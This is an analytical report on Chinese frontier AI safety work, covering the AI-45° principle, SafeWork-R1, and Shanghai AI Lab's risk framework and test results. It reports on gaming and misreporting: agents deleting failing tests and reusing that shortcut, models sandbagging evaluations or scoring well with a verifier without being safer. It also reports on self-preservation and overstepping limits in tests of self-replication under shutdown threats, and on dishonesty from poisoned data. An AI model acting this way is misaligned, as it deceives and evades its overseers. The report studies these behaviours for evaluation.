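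The wording also leaves unclear whether a model should be on the line or only move parallel to it. Suppose a developer's model scores 60 for capability and 20 for safety, and its successor scores 90 and 50. Both scores rose by 30 points, so the developer met the "same rate" condition, yet the new model is as far below the line as the old one. Zhou's warning against staying below the line suggests this would not satisfy him.

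### The roadmap

Yang and colleagues propose a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" as a way to reach the line. They borrow its structure from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who separated three kinds of causal question: which things occur together, what will happen if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

The bottom layer, "Approximate Alignment", uses patterns in data to make a model's behaviour resemble what people want. Developers can train the model on good answers or use "machine unlearning" to remove the influence of private or false information. Both methods could fail in situations the data did not cover.

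In the "Intervenable" layer, people or other AI systems can examine and correct a model as it learns or reasons. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Another is to change a feature inside the model and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues want future models to have reasoning steps that a person can trace, check and modify.

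A system at the top layer, "Reflectable", would examine its own decisions, predict their wider consequences and consider what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, it might choose a slower way to complete a task because it predicted that the faster way would damage something its instructions did not mention.

The paper combines these layers with five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy, and collaboration with people or other AI systems. Higher levels depend more on reflection. It places models such as Llama and Qwen at the perception level, and OpenAI's o1 at the reasoning level because o1 does some safety checking as it reasons.

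The ladder is a useful way to sort research, but its boundaries aren't fixed. In his July speech, Zhou put training on human preferences in the first stage. Yang and colleagues moved learning from human feedback to the second in December, and Sun and colleagues moved it back to the first in 2025. The ladder also doesn't measure how safe a system is. A system can reflect on its choices and still choose badly, so testers would have to judge it by what it does.

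### How the choice of scale moves the line

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A solves 60 per cent of the problems in a capability test and gives safe answers to 75 per cent of the questions in a safety test. Model B scores 95 per cent on capability and 90 per cent on safety. On raw percentages, A is above the 45° line and B is below it.

Test designers often rescale results so that the worst model in a comparison gets 0 and the best gets 100. Suppose safety scores in the group run from 60 to 90. A's safety score of 75 is halfway between them and becomes 50, while B's 90 becomes 100. A is now below the line and B above it. If capability scores run from 50 to 100 and the designers rescale them too, A's 60 becomes 20 and B's 95 becomes 90, which puts both models above the line.

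| Scale | Model A: capability, safety | Model B: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | 60, 75 (above) | 95, 90 (below) |
| Safety rescaled | 60, 50 (below) | 95, 100 (above) |
| Both rescaled | 20, 50 (above) | 90, 100 (above) |

Neither model has changed a single answer. Each version of the scale is defensible, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one.

The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of scale. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 84.2 on capability tests. The model scores 100 on a test of whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 16.8 on FLAMES, the laboratory's own benchmark of harmlessness and Chinese values. Depending on the test, it is about 16 points above the 45° line or 67 points below it. Both tests measure something real, and the laboratory's definition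 of safety is broad enough to include both, along with trustworthiness and other concerns.

### Could a dangerous model be on the line?

Whatever the scale, a critic can object that the line doesn't separate safe models from dangerous ones. A model that scores 95 out of 100 for both capability and safety is on the line. It may be fit for release if its safety failures are rude replies, but not if they are usable instructions for a biological weapon. A model that scores 20 for capability and 10 for safety is below the line, yet it may be too weak to hurt anyone.

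Expected harm depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how often it happens. If a new model could do a thousand times as much damage as the old one, its developer would need to make failures about a thousand times rarer just to keep expected harm the same. A safety score that rises by as many points as the capability score doesn't show that failures have become that much rarer.

The laboratory's best reply is to define the safety axis by what each level of capability requires. A model able to help with virology might need strong evidence that its safeguards withstand expert attack, while a simple translation program might need very little. A model would then be on the 45-degree line if it had the safeguards its capabilities require. This would make the principle testable, but the test would depend almost entirely on the list of requirements, and the angle would add almost nothing.

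A more modest test needs no common unit for capability and safety. If a developer's new model is more capable than its predecessor but less safe on the same tests, the balance has worsened on any sensible scale, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which model scored higher. An experiment in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) suggests how to apply this comparison. Most of the small models tested responded safely to more than 94 per cent of openly harmful requests, so the results are of little use for judging which is best balanced. But the rate for one model, Pangu-Embedded-7B, fell from 99.8 to 75.0 per cent when it used its "thinking" mode. If that mode also makes the model better at hard problems, as such modes are usually meant to, switching it on worsens the balance.

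This test can only detect a model that has become less safe. It would not detect safety improving too slowly, which is the more common complaint and the one Zhou makes.

### How SafeWork-R1 puts the principle into training

The laboratory released its report on SafeWork-R1 in July 2025. The model works with text and images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers built it from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing Alibaba model, using a training method they call SafeLadder, which has four main stages:

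1. The model learns from long worked examples of reasoning, many of which came from more capable "teacher" models.
2. Reinforcement learning first improves the model's general ability, then trains safety, values and general ability together. The researchers chose this order because models tended to forget safety when further training concentrated on difficult tasks.
3. More reinforcement learning favours shorter reasoning. For general questions, the researchers sort several answers by length and adjust the rewards in favour of the shorter half. They had found that reasoning often contained sensitive material even when the final answer was safe.
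4. The model learns to search for outside information and to state how confident it is. If its confidence stops matching its accuracy closely enough, the training method automatically gives reliability more weight.

People could not grade every answer during this training, so the researchers built three "verifiers", AI models that score another model's answers. They trained the safety verifier on about 45,000 examples involving images and text, with responses that people had labelled safe, unsafe or needlessly unhelpful, among other categories. They added 20,000 ordinary questions so that it would not reward a model for always refusing. They trained the value verifier on 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of situation. The knowledge verifier treats correct answers given with low confidence as bad, to discourage guessing.

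The laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with its base model and several commercial models. The percentages below are averages across five capability tests, four safety tests and two tests of values.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (base) | 61.2 | 63.4 | 49.9 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 52.2 |
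| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | 44.7 |

SafeWork-R1 improved on its base model in all three columns, which is good evidence that safety training need not make a model less capable overall. The largest gain, from 38.2 to 90.5 per cent, came on a test in which each request looks harmless but a careless answer would be unsafe. SafeWork-R1 also answered 99.2 per cent of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more. In tests that required searching for information, confident wrong answers fell from 43 to 8 per cent.

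The results fit the 45-degree line poorly, however. If the raw percentages are the scale, the base model was already about two points above the line on safety. SafeWork-R1 gained 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in capability, a path of about 73 degrees, and ended 20 points above the line. Taken literally, the principle would then imply that too much safety might be holding the model back. But if the values tests are the measure of safety, the base model was 11 points below the line and SafeWork-R1 is still 4 points below it.

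The table also appears to conflict with the laboratory's claim that leading models are far below the line. In the laboratory's own safety tests, Claude Opus 4 was slightly above the line and Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly below. Two months later, Sun and colleagues reproduced scores from a public benchmark site and reported that GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 scored much higher on capability than on safety. Both sets of scores may be accurate, since they come from different tests.

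### How far to trust the results

The laboratory measured all of this itself. Much of the comparison used public benchmarks, which others can rerun, but the jailbreak tests are less independent because the laboratory's safety verifier judged them, and the same kind of verifier had guided SafeWork-R1's training. A model can learn to score well with a verifier without becoming safer to the same degree. In these tests, SafeWork-R1 scored 90.2 per cent against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 60.6 per cent for the base model and 81.0 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as seriously harmful, and they acknowledged this as a limitation of the method.

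They also noticed that SafeWork-R1 adds more warnings to its answers, which bears on their interpretation that the model has "safety aha moments". They measured how closely the internal state of a model trained with SafeLadder matched a safe reference answer, and found sudden peaks at words such as "remember" and "avoid". The peaks might mark where the model recognises a danger, or they might show only that it has learned to write cautious phrases. Suppressing the internal signal and checking whether the answers became less safe would help to decide between these explanations.

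However, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3 to 74.9 per cent. The laboratory calls this "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because the loss of 11.4 points is larger than the average gain on the capability tests.

It is also unclear whether safety training contributed to the gain in capability, since SafeLadder includes a lot of general training and examples from stronger models. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same general training without the safety part. Other research suggests that safety training can reduce capability a lot or very little, depending on the method. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a safety method called R2D cut a smaller Qwen model's average reasoning score from 81.28 to 61.43 per cent, while the study's own two methods kept it at about 80. SafeWork-R1 is an encouraging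 case, but it doesn't show that safety and capability always rise together, or that they rise at the same rate.

Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) goes further, claiming that such work is putting the "law" into practice. The article, from a state media service, also says that the laboratory has tested nearly a hundred models and trained more than 200 companies in safety. The testing and training may well be useful, but the laboratory could have provided both without the AI-45° principle.

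### What R²AI adds

SafeWork-R1 is a single model, trained once. In a September 2025 paper, Sun, Zhou and their colleagues proposed R²AI ("Resistant and Resilient AI"), a design for keeping a system safe as it continues to change. Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means recovering from unexpected ones. The paper reports no experiments.

A "fast" safety model would filter requests and answers immediately and pass difficult cases to a "slow" model that reasons about them. Both would train in a "safety wind tunnel", where an AI attacker looks for weaknesses and a verifier judges the responses. Failures found in real use would feed into new simulated attacks. The paper compares this to an immune system strengthened by exposure to disease. It also proposes that the system form its own goals under continual supervision, whereas some other researchers would rather build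 AI tools with no goals of their own. The paper acknowledges that such goals might drift away from what people intended.

They support the design with a short mathematical argument. They assume that developers can build one system that is verifiably within a defined safety margin, and that whenever a system is within the margin, some method of updating it will produce a new version that is also within it. It follows by induction that every later version will be safe.

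The proof is valid, but the second assumption contains almost everything that is hard about AI safety. It would also have to hold without exception. If each update independently had a 99 per cent chance of preserving safety, a system would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 updates without a failure. An unsafe update that the verifier wrongly passed would also count as safe.

The authors expect some failures and include a "reset-and-recover" step. If a system crosses a red line, it stops, and its developers use trusted earlier versions to find the fault and rebuild from a safe point. This is the most practical addition to the original principle, because it specifies what should happen after a serious failure. But it works only if someone notices in time and the developers still control the system, which they don't for downloaded copies of open-weight models. The authors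 also recognise that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

### Balance or a stopping point

Under a rule that halts development at a danger threshold, by contrast, a developer whose model reaches a specified ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, must stop until certain safeguards are in place. This applies regardless of the developer's average safety score or how long it has already spent below the 45° line.

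The AI-45° principle allows temporary imbalances between capability and safety but does not define "temporary". A company could release a model whose capabilities were well ahead of its safety and promise that safety would catch up later, and outsiders would have no deadline for judging whether it had broken that promise. If the model were dangerous enough, it could cause harm before safety caught up.

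Halting rules also have problems. Testers may miss an ability, and a company under commercial pressure may raise the threshold as its models approach it. Developers have little reason to invest in safety while their models are well below a threshold, whereas under the AI-45° principle they would invest steadily from the beginning. Yang and colleagues seem to recognise that both approaches are needed. They present the yellow line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, with basic testing for models below the warning threshold and stricter safeguards for those above it. A regulator could enforce such thresholds even without agreement on how to draw the 45° line.

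## How does Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk framework work, and what has its testing found?

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guideline for developers of general-purpose models. A developer tests a model for several severe risks and uses the framework's thresholds to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone for each one. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

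The laboratory has published two rounds of tests based on the framework. In July 2025 its researchers put none of the 18 models they tested in the red zone, but put most in the yellow zone for persuasion and could not rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026 they reported that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive, and that a small amount of bad training data could make a model dishonest. Neither round included any of the laboratory's own models.

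### The six stages

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) explains the stages in detail. It is a companion to the main framework and covers models that anyone can download. Concordia wrote it with the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI.

The first stage is risk identification, in which a developer works out how its model could cause severe harm. The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Misuse includes a criminal using a model to break into a bank's computers, and loss of control includes a model copying itself to other machines without permission. Systemic risks arise when many systems interact, for example when several AI agents cooperate in a fraud.

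The developer then needs thresholds, with red lines marking outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines giving early warning of them. Risk analysis comes next and consists largely of testing, which should begin before training and continue after release. In the fourth stage, risk evaluation, the developer compares the results with the lines and chooses a zone.

In the fifth stage, mitigation, a developer whose model is in the yellow zone keeps adding safeguards and retesting the model until the risk is acceptable. The last stage, governance, covers risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company. Without it, the team that wants to release a model could also decide whether it is safe.

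### How the framework relates a model to the world around it

The framework analyzes risk by considering three things together, abbreviated E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is where and under what conditions people use the model. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is the ability that makes the harm possible.

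All three matter. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws may reduce risk if only a bank's security staff can use it, on an isolated network. The same model is more dangerous if anonymous users can connect it to the internet, although its capability has not changed.

Tse and colleagues focus especially on "bottleneck" capabilities, which largely determine whether someone can cause a given harm. An amateur trying to make a biological weapon may find plenty of facts in textbooks but be unable to work out why an experiment keeps failing. A model that could help troubleshoot the experiment would add more risk than one that only repeated the textbooks.

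*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab's report on the first round of tests, defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome through a particular combination of environment, threat source and capability. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with continued monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.

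Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Good cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA increase it. In their version, a model crosses a threshold when its environment, threat sources and capability together produce more risk than society can absorb. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each part.

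This is realistic, since a model that finds old software flaws does little damage once everyone has repaired them. But it makes the threshold hard to enforce. A developer could defend a release by claiming that society had become more resilient, and outsiders would have no formula for checking the claim. The same model could also be acceptable in a country with strong defences but unacceptable in one with weak defences, even though a downloadable model is available in both.

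### Persuasion, from scenario to response

Persuasion is a good example because most of the models tested in 2025 reached the yellow zone for it. Suppose a political group, the threat source, wants to mislead voters. It runs thousands of accounts on a lightly moderated social network, the deployment environment. The enabling capability is the model's skill at changing people's minds in conversation. The red line concerns large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

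Testing this by misleading real voters would be unethical, so the researchers use a smaller-scale proxy. They test whether a model can significantly change the opinion of a person or another AI model through dialogue. Such a change is especially worrying if the model uses hidden or unfair influence against the target's interests.

The score measures the shift in a target's opinion. If the target's agreement with a claim rose from 3 to 5 out of 10 during the conversation, the shift would be two points. To interpret the score, a tester would also want to know how much the target's opinion shifts after talking to a skilled human or reading a leaflet. Tse and colleagues recommend such comparisons for downloadable models, because a model adds little risk if it only reproduces what cheap existing tools can do.

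A yellow rating calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the framework's later edition, these include checking users' identities, restricting what they can ask and what the model can answer, and overseeing where it is used. Such measures could help a company notice one customer running thousands of political conversations, but they would be less effective against manipulation in a single conversation, which may look like ordinary advice.

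A large change of opinion is also not always harmful. A model that talks someone out of a false belief about vaccines would get a high score, though most people would approve of what it did. Unless the tests separate fair argument from manipulation, a yellow rating may partly reflect how well a model explains things. With most models in yellow, the rating also does little to show which models need attention first.

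### What the researchers tested in July 2025

Six of the 18 models came from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and the French company Mistral AI. Anyone could download 13 of them. The researchers chose models of different sizes and generations, including both ordinary and reasoning models, to see whether risk changed with ability.

The laboratory first measured general ability in areas such as coding, mathematics and tool use, mostly with its own OpenCompass platform. For tasks that required a model to act over several steps, it used Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the British AI safety institute. Scores varied widely. On GAIA, one of the multi-step tests, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2, while Meta's smallest model scored 4.9.

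The risk tests covered seven areas:

| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and attacks without human help | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in biology protocols; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Yellow possible for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
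| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately poor performance in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by several agents working together | No zone |

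The absence of red ratings is only partly reassuring, because the ratings depend in part on the researchers' estimates. A red line is an outcome in the world, which depends on who uses a model and where, but a laboratory can measure only what the model does in a test. The researchers left collusion without a zone for a related reason: according to a note, they could not assess it from the relationship between model capability and risk alone.

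Shanghai AI Lab's most cautious verdict was on biological and chemical risks, where it could not rule out yellow for most models and said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. Two of the tests in this area combine a model's knowledge of hazardous materials with how often it refuses to share that knowledge. A good result may therefore mean less for a downloadable model, because users can remove its refusals.

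The all-green rating for uncontrolled AI research is evidence about only one kind of deception, in which a model appears to accept its developer's goal while secretly working towards another. The experiment did not measure whether a model could design or train a better AI system. A model that is open about its goals could still be able to improve itself faster than people could supervise.

Most models were in the green zone for self-replication, but the report's summary table rates this area as more serious than any other that received a zone, presumably because of the reasoning models in the yellow zone. Those models are the main concern because later systems are more likely to resemble them than a small model from 2024. Since the sample includes so many weak models, the results for the strongest few are more informative than those for the majority.

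The sample also left out some of the strongest models of the time. It included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but not the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4. The laboratory evidently had some access to those two, because it published benchmark scores for both that same month in its comparison with SafeWork-R1. Its conclusion that "all recent frontier AI models" were in the green and yellow zones was therefore too broad.

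The most useful finding may be that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined among newly released models. This might mean that companies had weakened their safeguards, or that the models had become more capable while their safeguards stayed the same. A company could fix the first problem by restoring its old safeguards, but the second would require new ones.

### What version 1.5 added in February 2026

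For the next edition of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's researchers tested 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Eight of the 13 came from Chinese companies, among them Moonshot, Zhipu AI, Tencent and ByteDance, but none came from DeepSeek this time.

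The update covered five areas and left out collusion and biological and chemical risks. Omitting biological and chemical risks is unfortunate, because the researchers in 2025 were least able to reach a conclusion about these risks and asked for more work.

To test cyber offence, the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to one of their benchmarks, for a total of 32 test environments. In a separate set of hacking challenges, models with better general reasoning did better. The models solved easy and moderately difficult challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex analysis of software. When a first attempt failed, they usually struggled to find the mistake and change their approach.

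That limit applied to models available by the end of January 2026, and it could disappear quickly. If hacking skill rises with general reasoning, a developer may make a model better at cyberattacks without meaning to. Difficulty with long planning was one of the two things holding the models back, and Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from METR, an American testing organisation, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months.

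The researchers also had AI systems compete repeatedly as red and blue teams, and report that this raised the rate at which the defending blue teams fixed weaknesses.

In the persuasion tests, models tried to change the opinions of other models, and recent reasoning models were significantly better at it than earlier generations. The researchers developed a training method that reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36 per cent without lowering general ability.

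The researchers describe this as a way to reduce "persuasion vulnerabilities", so it seems to make the target model harder to influence. That could help an AI agent that is negotiating with another agent or reading a web page designed to mislead it. It would not protect a voter talking to a persuasive chatbot. Reducing that risk would require changing the chatbot or how people can use it.

The work on deception examined "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes dishonest in unrelated areas. Liu and colleagues found that this happened even when bad examples made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the data. Reducing the proportion improved honesty only slightly, so a developer can't assume that a mostly clean dataset is safe. The researchers still recommend removing as many bad examples as possible.

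To study the risk of uncontrolled AI research, the researchers looked at "misevolution". Some agents save notes about what worked and build reusable tools, which lets them change without any new training. For instance, an agent might finish a programming task by deleting a test that its code had failed, save this as a successful method, and start with the same shortcut next time.

Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. They continued to exploit badly designed rewards and reuse unsafe tools at rates the researchers considered significant. An agent that passes testing before release may behave differently after months of accumulating notes, so the developer would need to test it again with its memory and tools in place.

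In a more encouraging result, the researchers monitored OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as it interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that such interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". They were right to be tentative, because even if an agent stays safe while reading ordinary posts for a short time, that is weak evidence that it would stay safe when other agents deliberately try to corrupt it.

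The self-replication tests now include a setting with limited resources and repeated threats to shut the agent down. The researchers looked for agents that acquire too many resources or act to ensure their own survival. This setting is acceptable for an early warning, since the purpose is to discover what a model might do under pressure. But the artificial threat may provoke behaviour that would be rare in normal use, and the results would not show how often it happens there.

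Liu and colleagues summarise their results as changes in scores and behaviour, without sorting the new models into zones. This makes the two rounds difficult to compare. The summary shows that persuasion has become more effective, but not whether any model has moved closer to the red zone.

### Version 2.0 and the problem of downloadable models

The laboratory and Concordia released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It sets red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. According to Tse and colleagues, many of the framework's measures assume that the developer can still restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it after release.

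Developers cannot apply these controls to copies of a model that people have downloaded. This problem was already evident in the 2025 results. Most of the tested models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which called for controlled deployment, but anyone could download 13 of the 18.

The companion document tries to fix this by changing what each zone means for a downloadable model. In the green zone, the developer can release the model fully, but only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone maliciously retrained it. In yellow, the developer should release it in stages or limit access to approved users. In red, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model turns out to be red after release, the companies that host or use it have to take over managing the risk.

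Tse and colleagues also want a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities when a model is downloadable, because more people can misuse it and fewer safeguards will survive. They think removing hazardous material from the data before training is among the most durable defences. A user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, but someone could still supply it later, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

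They also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate when a developer approves each release separately. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the risk will nearly double after seven releases, even if each increase looked acceptable. Periodically comparing the latest model with a fixed starting point, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this.

The companion leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that openness makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. This is debatable, because although openness may not make a model more likely to copy itself or resist shutdown, it makes the consequences harder to contain, since the developer can't shut down copies on other people's servers. Tse and colleagues promise to add the risk if new evidence appears, but the models concerned might already have been released by then.

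### Who decides where the lines are?

The laboratory and Concordia AI chose the thresholds themselves. Concordia has disclosed that its technical staff also contributed to the first test report, so people from one organisation helped both to set the thresholds and to test models against them. This can be efficient, since they know what each threshold is meant to detect, but it also means that no independent party examined the thresholds or the report's conclusions.

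A company that wanted a looser yellow line could write its own, and the laboratory, as a developer itself, has a reason to avoid a strict one. There is no evidence that this incentive influenced its choices, but a regulator or a panel of outside scientists would be better placed to set limits that apply to everyone.

Vague thresholds are common elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from a 2026 workshop, concludes that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and similar proposals are "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". A more exact threshold might state the highest acceptable chance of an attack that kills a certain number of people. Nobody has enough data to calculate that chance reliably for a new AI model, so a precise figure could give false confidence.

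Existing safety standards are of limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey that lists Concordia among its contributors' institutions, points out that most risk-management standards for AI were designed for systems with a single narrow purpose. A standard for software that reads X-rays can specify what counts as a wrong answer, but this is harder for a general-purpose model, which may do thousands of jobs, including some its developer never considered.

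### Could the tests understate the danger?

A test can easily miss an ability if the tester doesn't try hard enough to bring it out. Researchers call this work "elicitation", and it can involve better instructions, more attempts, extra tools or further training. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss the ability, but 50 independent attempts have about a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. An attacker whose model is cheap to run can make many more attempts.

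Tse and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests, which only send questions to a model and examine its answers, can show just "the lower bound of worst-case behavior". They say testers need to attack a downloadable model directly before its release, for example by training it to do harm, to find out what a determined user could get from it.

This advice is a reason not to rely too heavily on the green verdicts of 2025, particularly for the 13 downloadable models. The researchers called their boundaries preliminary and said that the results reflected their current understanding.

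Some models may also perform badly on purpose, hiding an ability so that they aren't supervised more closely. The 2025 tests included checks for this behavior, which the researchers call sandbagging. If a model gets a yellow rating for deception, testers should therefore re-examine its green ratings, perhaps by reading its reasoning or training it to do its best.

### Has anyone reproduced the results?

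Outsiders could repeat parts of the work because the researchers used public tools and benchmarks such as Inspect and CyBench, a collection of hacking challenges. AI Frontiers judged that the laboratory's evaluations built on global best practices, though this opinion of the method does not confirm the numbers.

Concordia runs its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and its results broadly agree that risks have been growing. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of its earlier results, reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. But OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and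 then fell.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method could explain some of the increase. Even so, the laboratory's conclusions from 2025 are a poor guide to current models. Because Concordia co-wrote the framework, its monitoring isn't independent confirmation.

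*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) might offer a more independent comparison. It presents a separate set of frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partners. Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, is a co-author. Different tests can't reproduce the Shanghai results exactly, but if both teams tested the same models and ranked them similarly, the rankings would be more credible.

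A publications page on Tsinghua University's website lists the first test report as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted the work. It does not name the institutions or explain what they adopted. Using one of the tests would be very different from accepting the thresholds, and a published example could easily show either.

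### Does the laboratory test its own models?

All 31 models tested in the two rounds came from companies. Neither round included the laboratory's own Intern models or SafeWork-R1, which it released in the same month as the first test report. The safety tests that SafeWork-R1's developers reported did not establish which of the framework's risk zones the model falls in for self-replication, deception or cyber offence.

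The omission may be innocent. The laboratory wanted to examine widely used models, and its own may be less capable than the leading ones. Its researchers may also run the tests privately. But the framework is a guideline for developers, and the laboratory is itself a developer. It could run the existing tests on its next model, publish the model's zone for each risk before release, and let another institute check the results. This would give other developers an example to follow, including a record of what the laboratory did if any risk was rated yellow.

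## Do Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab produce little frontier-safety research, and if so why?

Peng Cheng Laboratory probably publishes little research on frontier risk, although its director, Gao Wen, has warned about loss of control since at least 2021. The evidence on Zhejiang Lab is too thin for even a cautious answer. Neither judgement rests on a full count of papers by affiliation, which would be the best evidence, so there may be no low output to explain.

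### The visible research

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives three examples of safety-related papers by Peng Cheng researchers other than Gao, all from 2023 or 2024. One is about making an AI model's watermark harder to remove, which can help a developer prove that someone has copied the model. Another deals with people's disagreement over which of two answers is better, which complicates training a model on human preferences. The third is CDEval, a benchmark that places language models on cultural spectra, such as individualism versus collectivism.

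None of these topics is a frontier risk. The watermark comes closest because it might help identify a stolen model, but it wouldn't stop the thief from using the model.

Three papers are a small sample. If a quarter of the laboratory's safety papers concerned frontier risk, three picked at random would include no frontier-risk papers about 42 per cent of the time. But the survey was meant to find work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, so it would presumably have cited a Peng Cheng paper on dangerous capabilities if its researchers had found one. The absence of such a paper is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than it would be in a random sample.

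Concordia AI's 2024 list of leading safety groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* also suggests that the two laboratories produce little frontier-safety research, since at least ten of the eleven groups belong to other institutions. However, a group needed a researcher who had supervised at least three qualifying papers. A laboratory with five senior researchers who had each supervised two could have produced ten papers and still missed the list. The list is also more than two years old.

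Zhejiang Lab is not among the state-backed research institutions that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* assesses, which is mild evidence that it had no prominent safety programme by October 2024. The evidence is only mild because the survey drew its list partly from English-language writing and could easily have missed a laboratory that such writing had ignored.

### What the laboratories do instead

Peng Cheng Laboratory supplies computing power and is one of China's main "cyber ranges", simulated environments for practising attacks on computer networks and defending them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said it was unclear whether the lab had supplied computing power for any advanced model since the two it helped to train in 2021. Zhejiang Lab also concentrates on computing, and if the reported $1.25 billion from its province is even roughly right, it can afford a safety team.

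Counting papers by affiliation could understate Peng Cheng Laboratory's role in safety research. A university group might run its experiments on the laboratory's computers and credit it only in the acknowledgements, though how often this happens is unknown.

### Gao Wen's 2021 paper

Gao sets out his concerns most fully in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), which he wrote with BAAI's Huang Tiejun and five others. The paper traces the danger to three sources.

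The first is that people can't explain how a model reaches its results. A doctor might know from statistics that a diagnostic system is usually right, but not which factors it considered for a particular patient, so the doctor would find it hard to trust the diagnosis completely. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The paper's example is a European rocket that failed because a piece of data had more digits than the hardware could handle. The third is a system that develops "autonomous consciousness" and begins to redesign itself, improving faster than people can follow.

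Liu and colleagues propose assessing an AGI's capability, motivation and behaviour. They say capability reaches a critical point when a computer can design intelligence without human help. Their concern about motivation is whether a system that surpasses people in everything would still obey them.

Their discussion of behaviour is the most relevant to current testing. They compare people and an AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an owner and a hired manager who knows the business better. An AGI could adapt its strategy to its situation, so good behaviour in early tests would not show that it will be reliable later. This is a serious objection to much of the testing that BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have done since.

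For the research stage, the paper recommends strictly limiting an AGI's values. It separates a "value network", which guides the system's reasoning, from an "action network", which carries out actions. The paper says the reasoning would be extremely difficult to constrain, so it suggests adding explicit rules to the action network by hand. A separate monitor would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt the system if it began to depart from acceptable values.

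For the stage when people are using AGI, Liu and colleagues consider four ways to shape its motivation, all taken from Nick Bostrom. Developers could:

- give the system explicit rules or goals;
- limit its ambitions;
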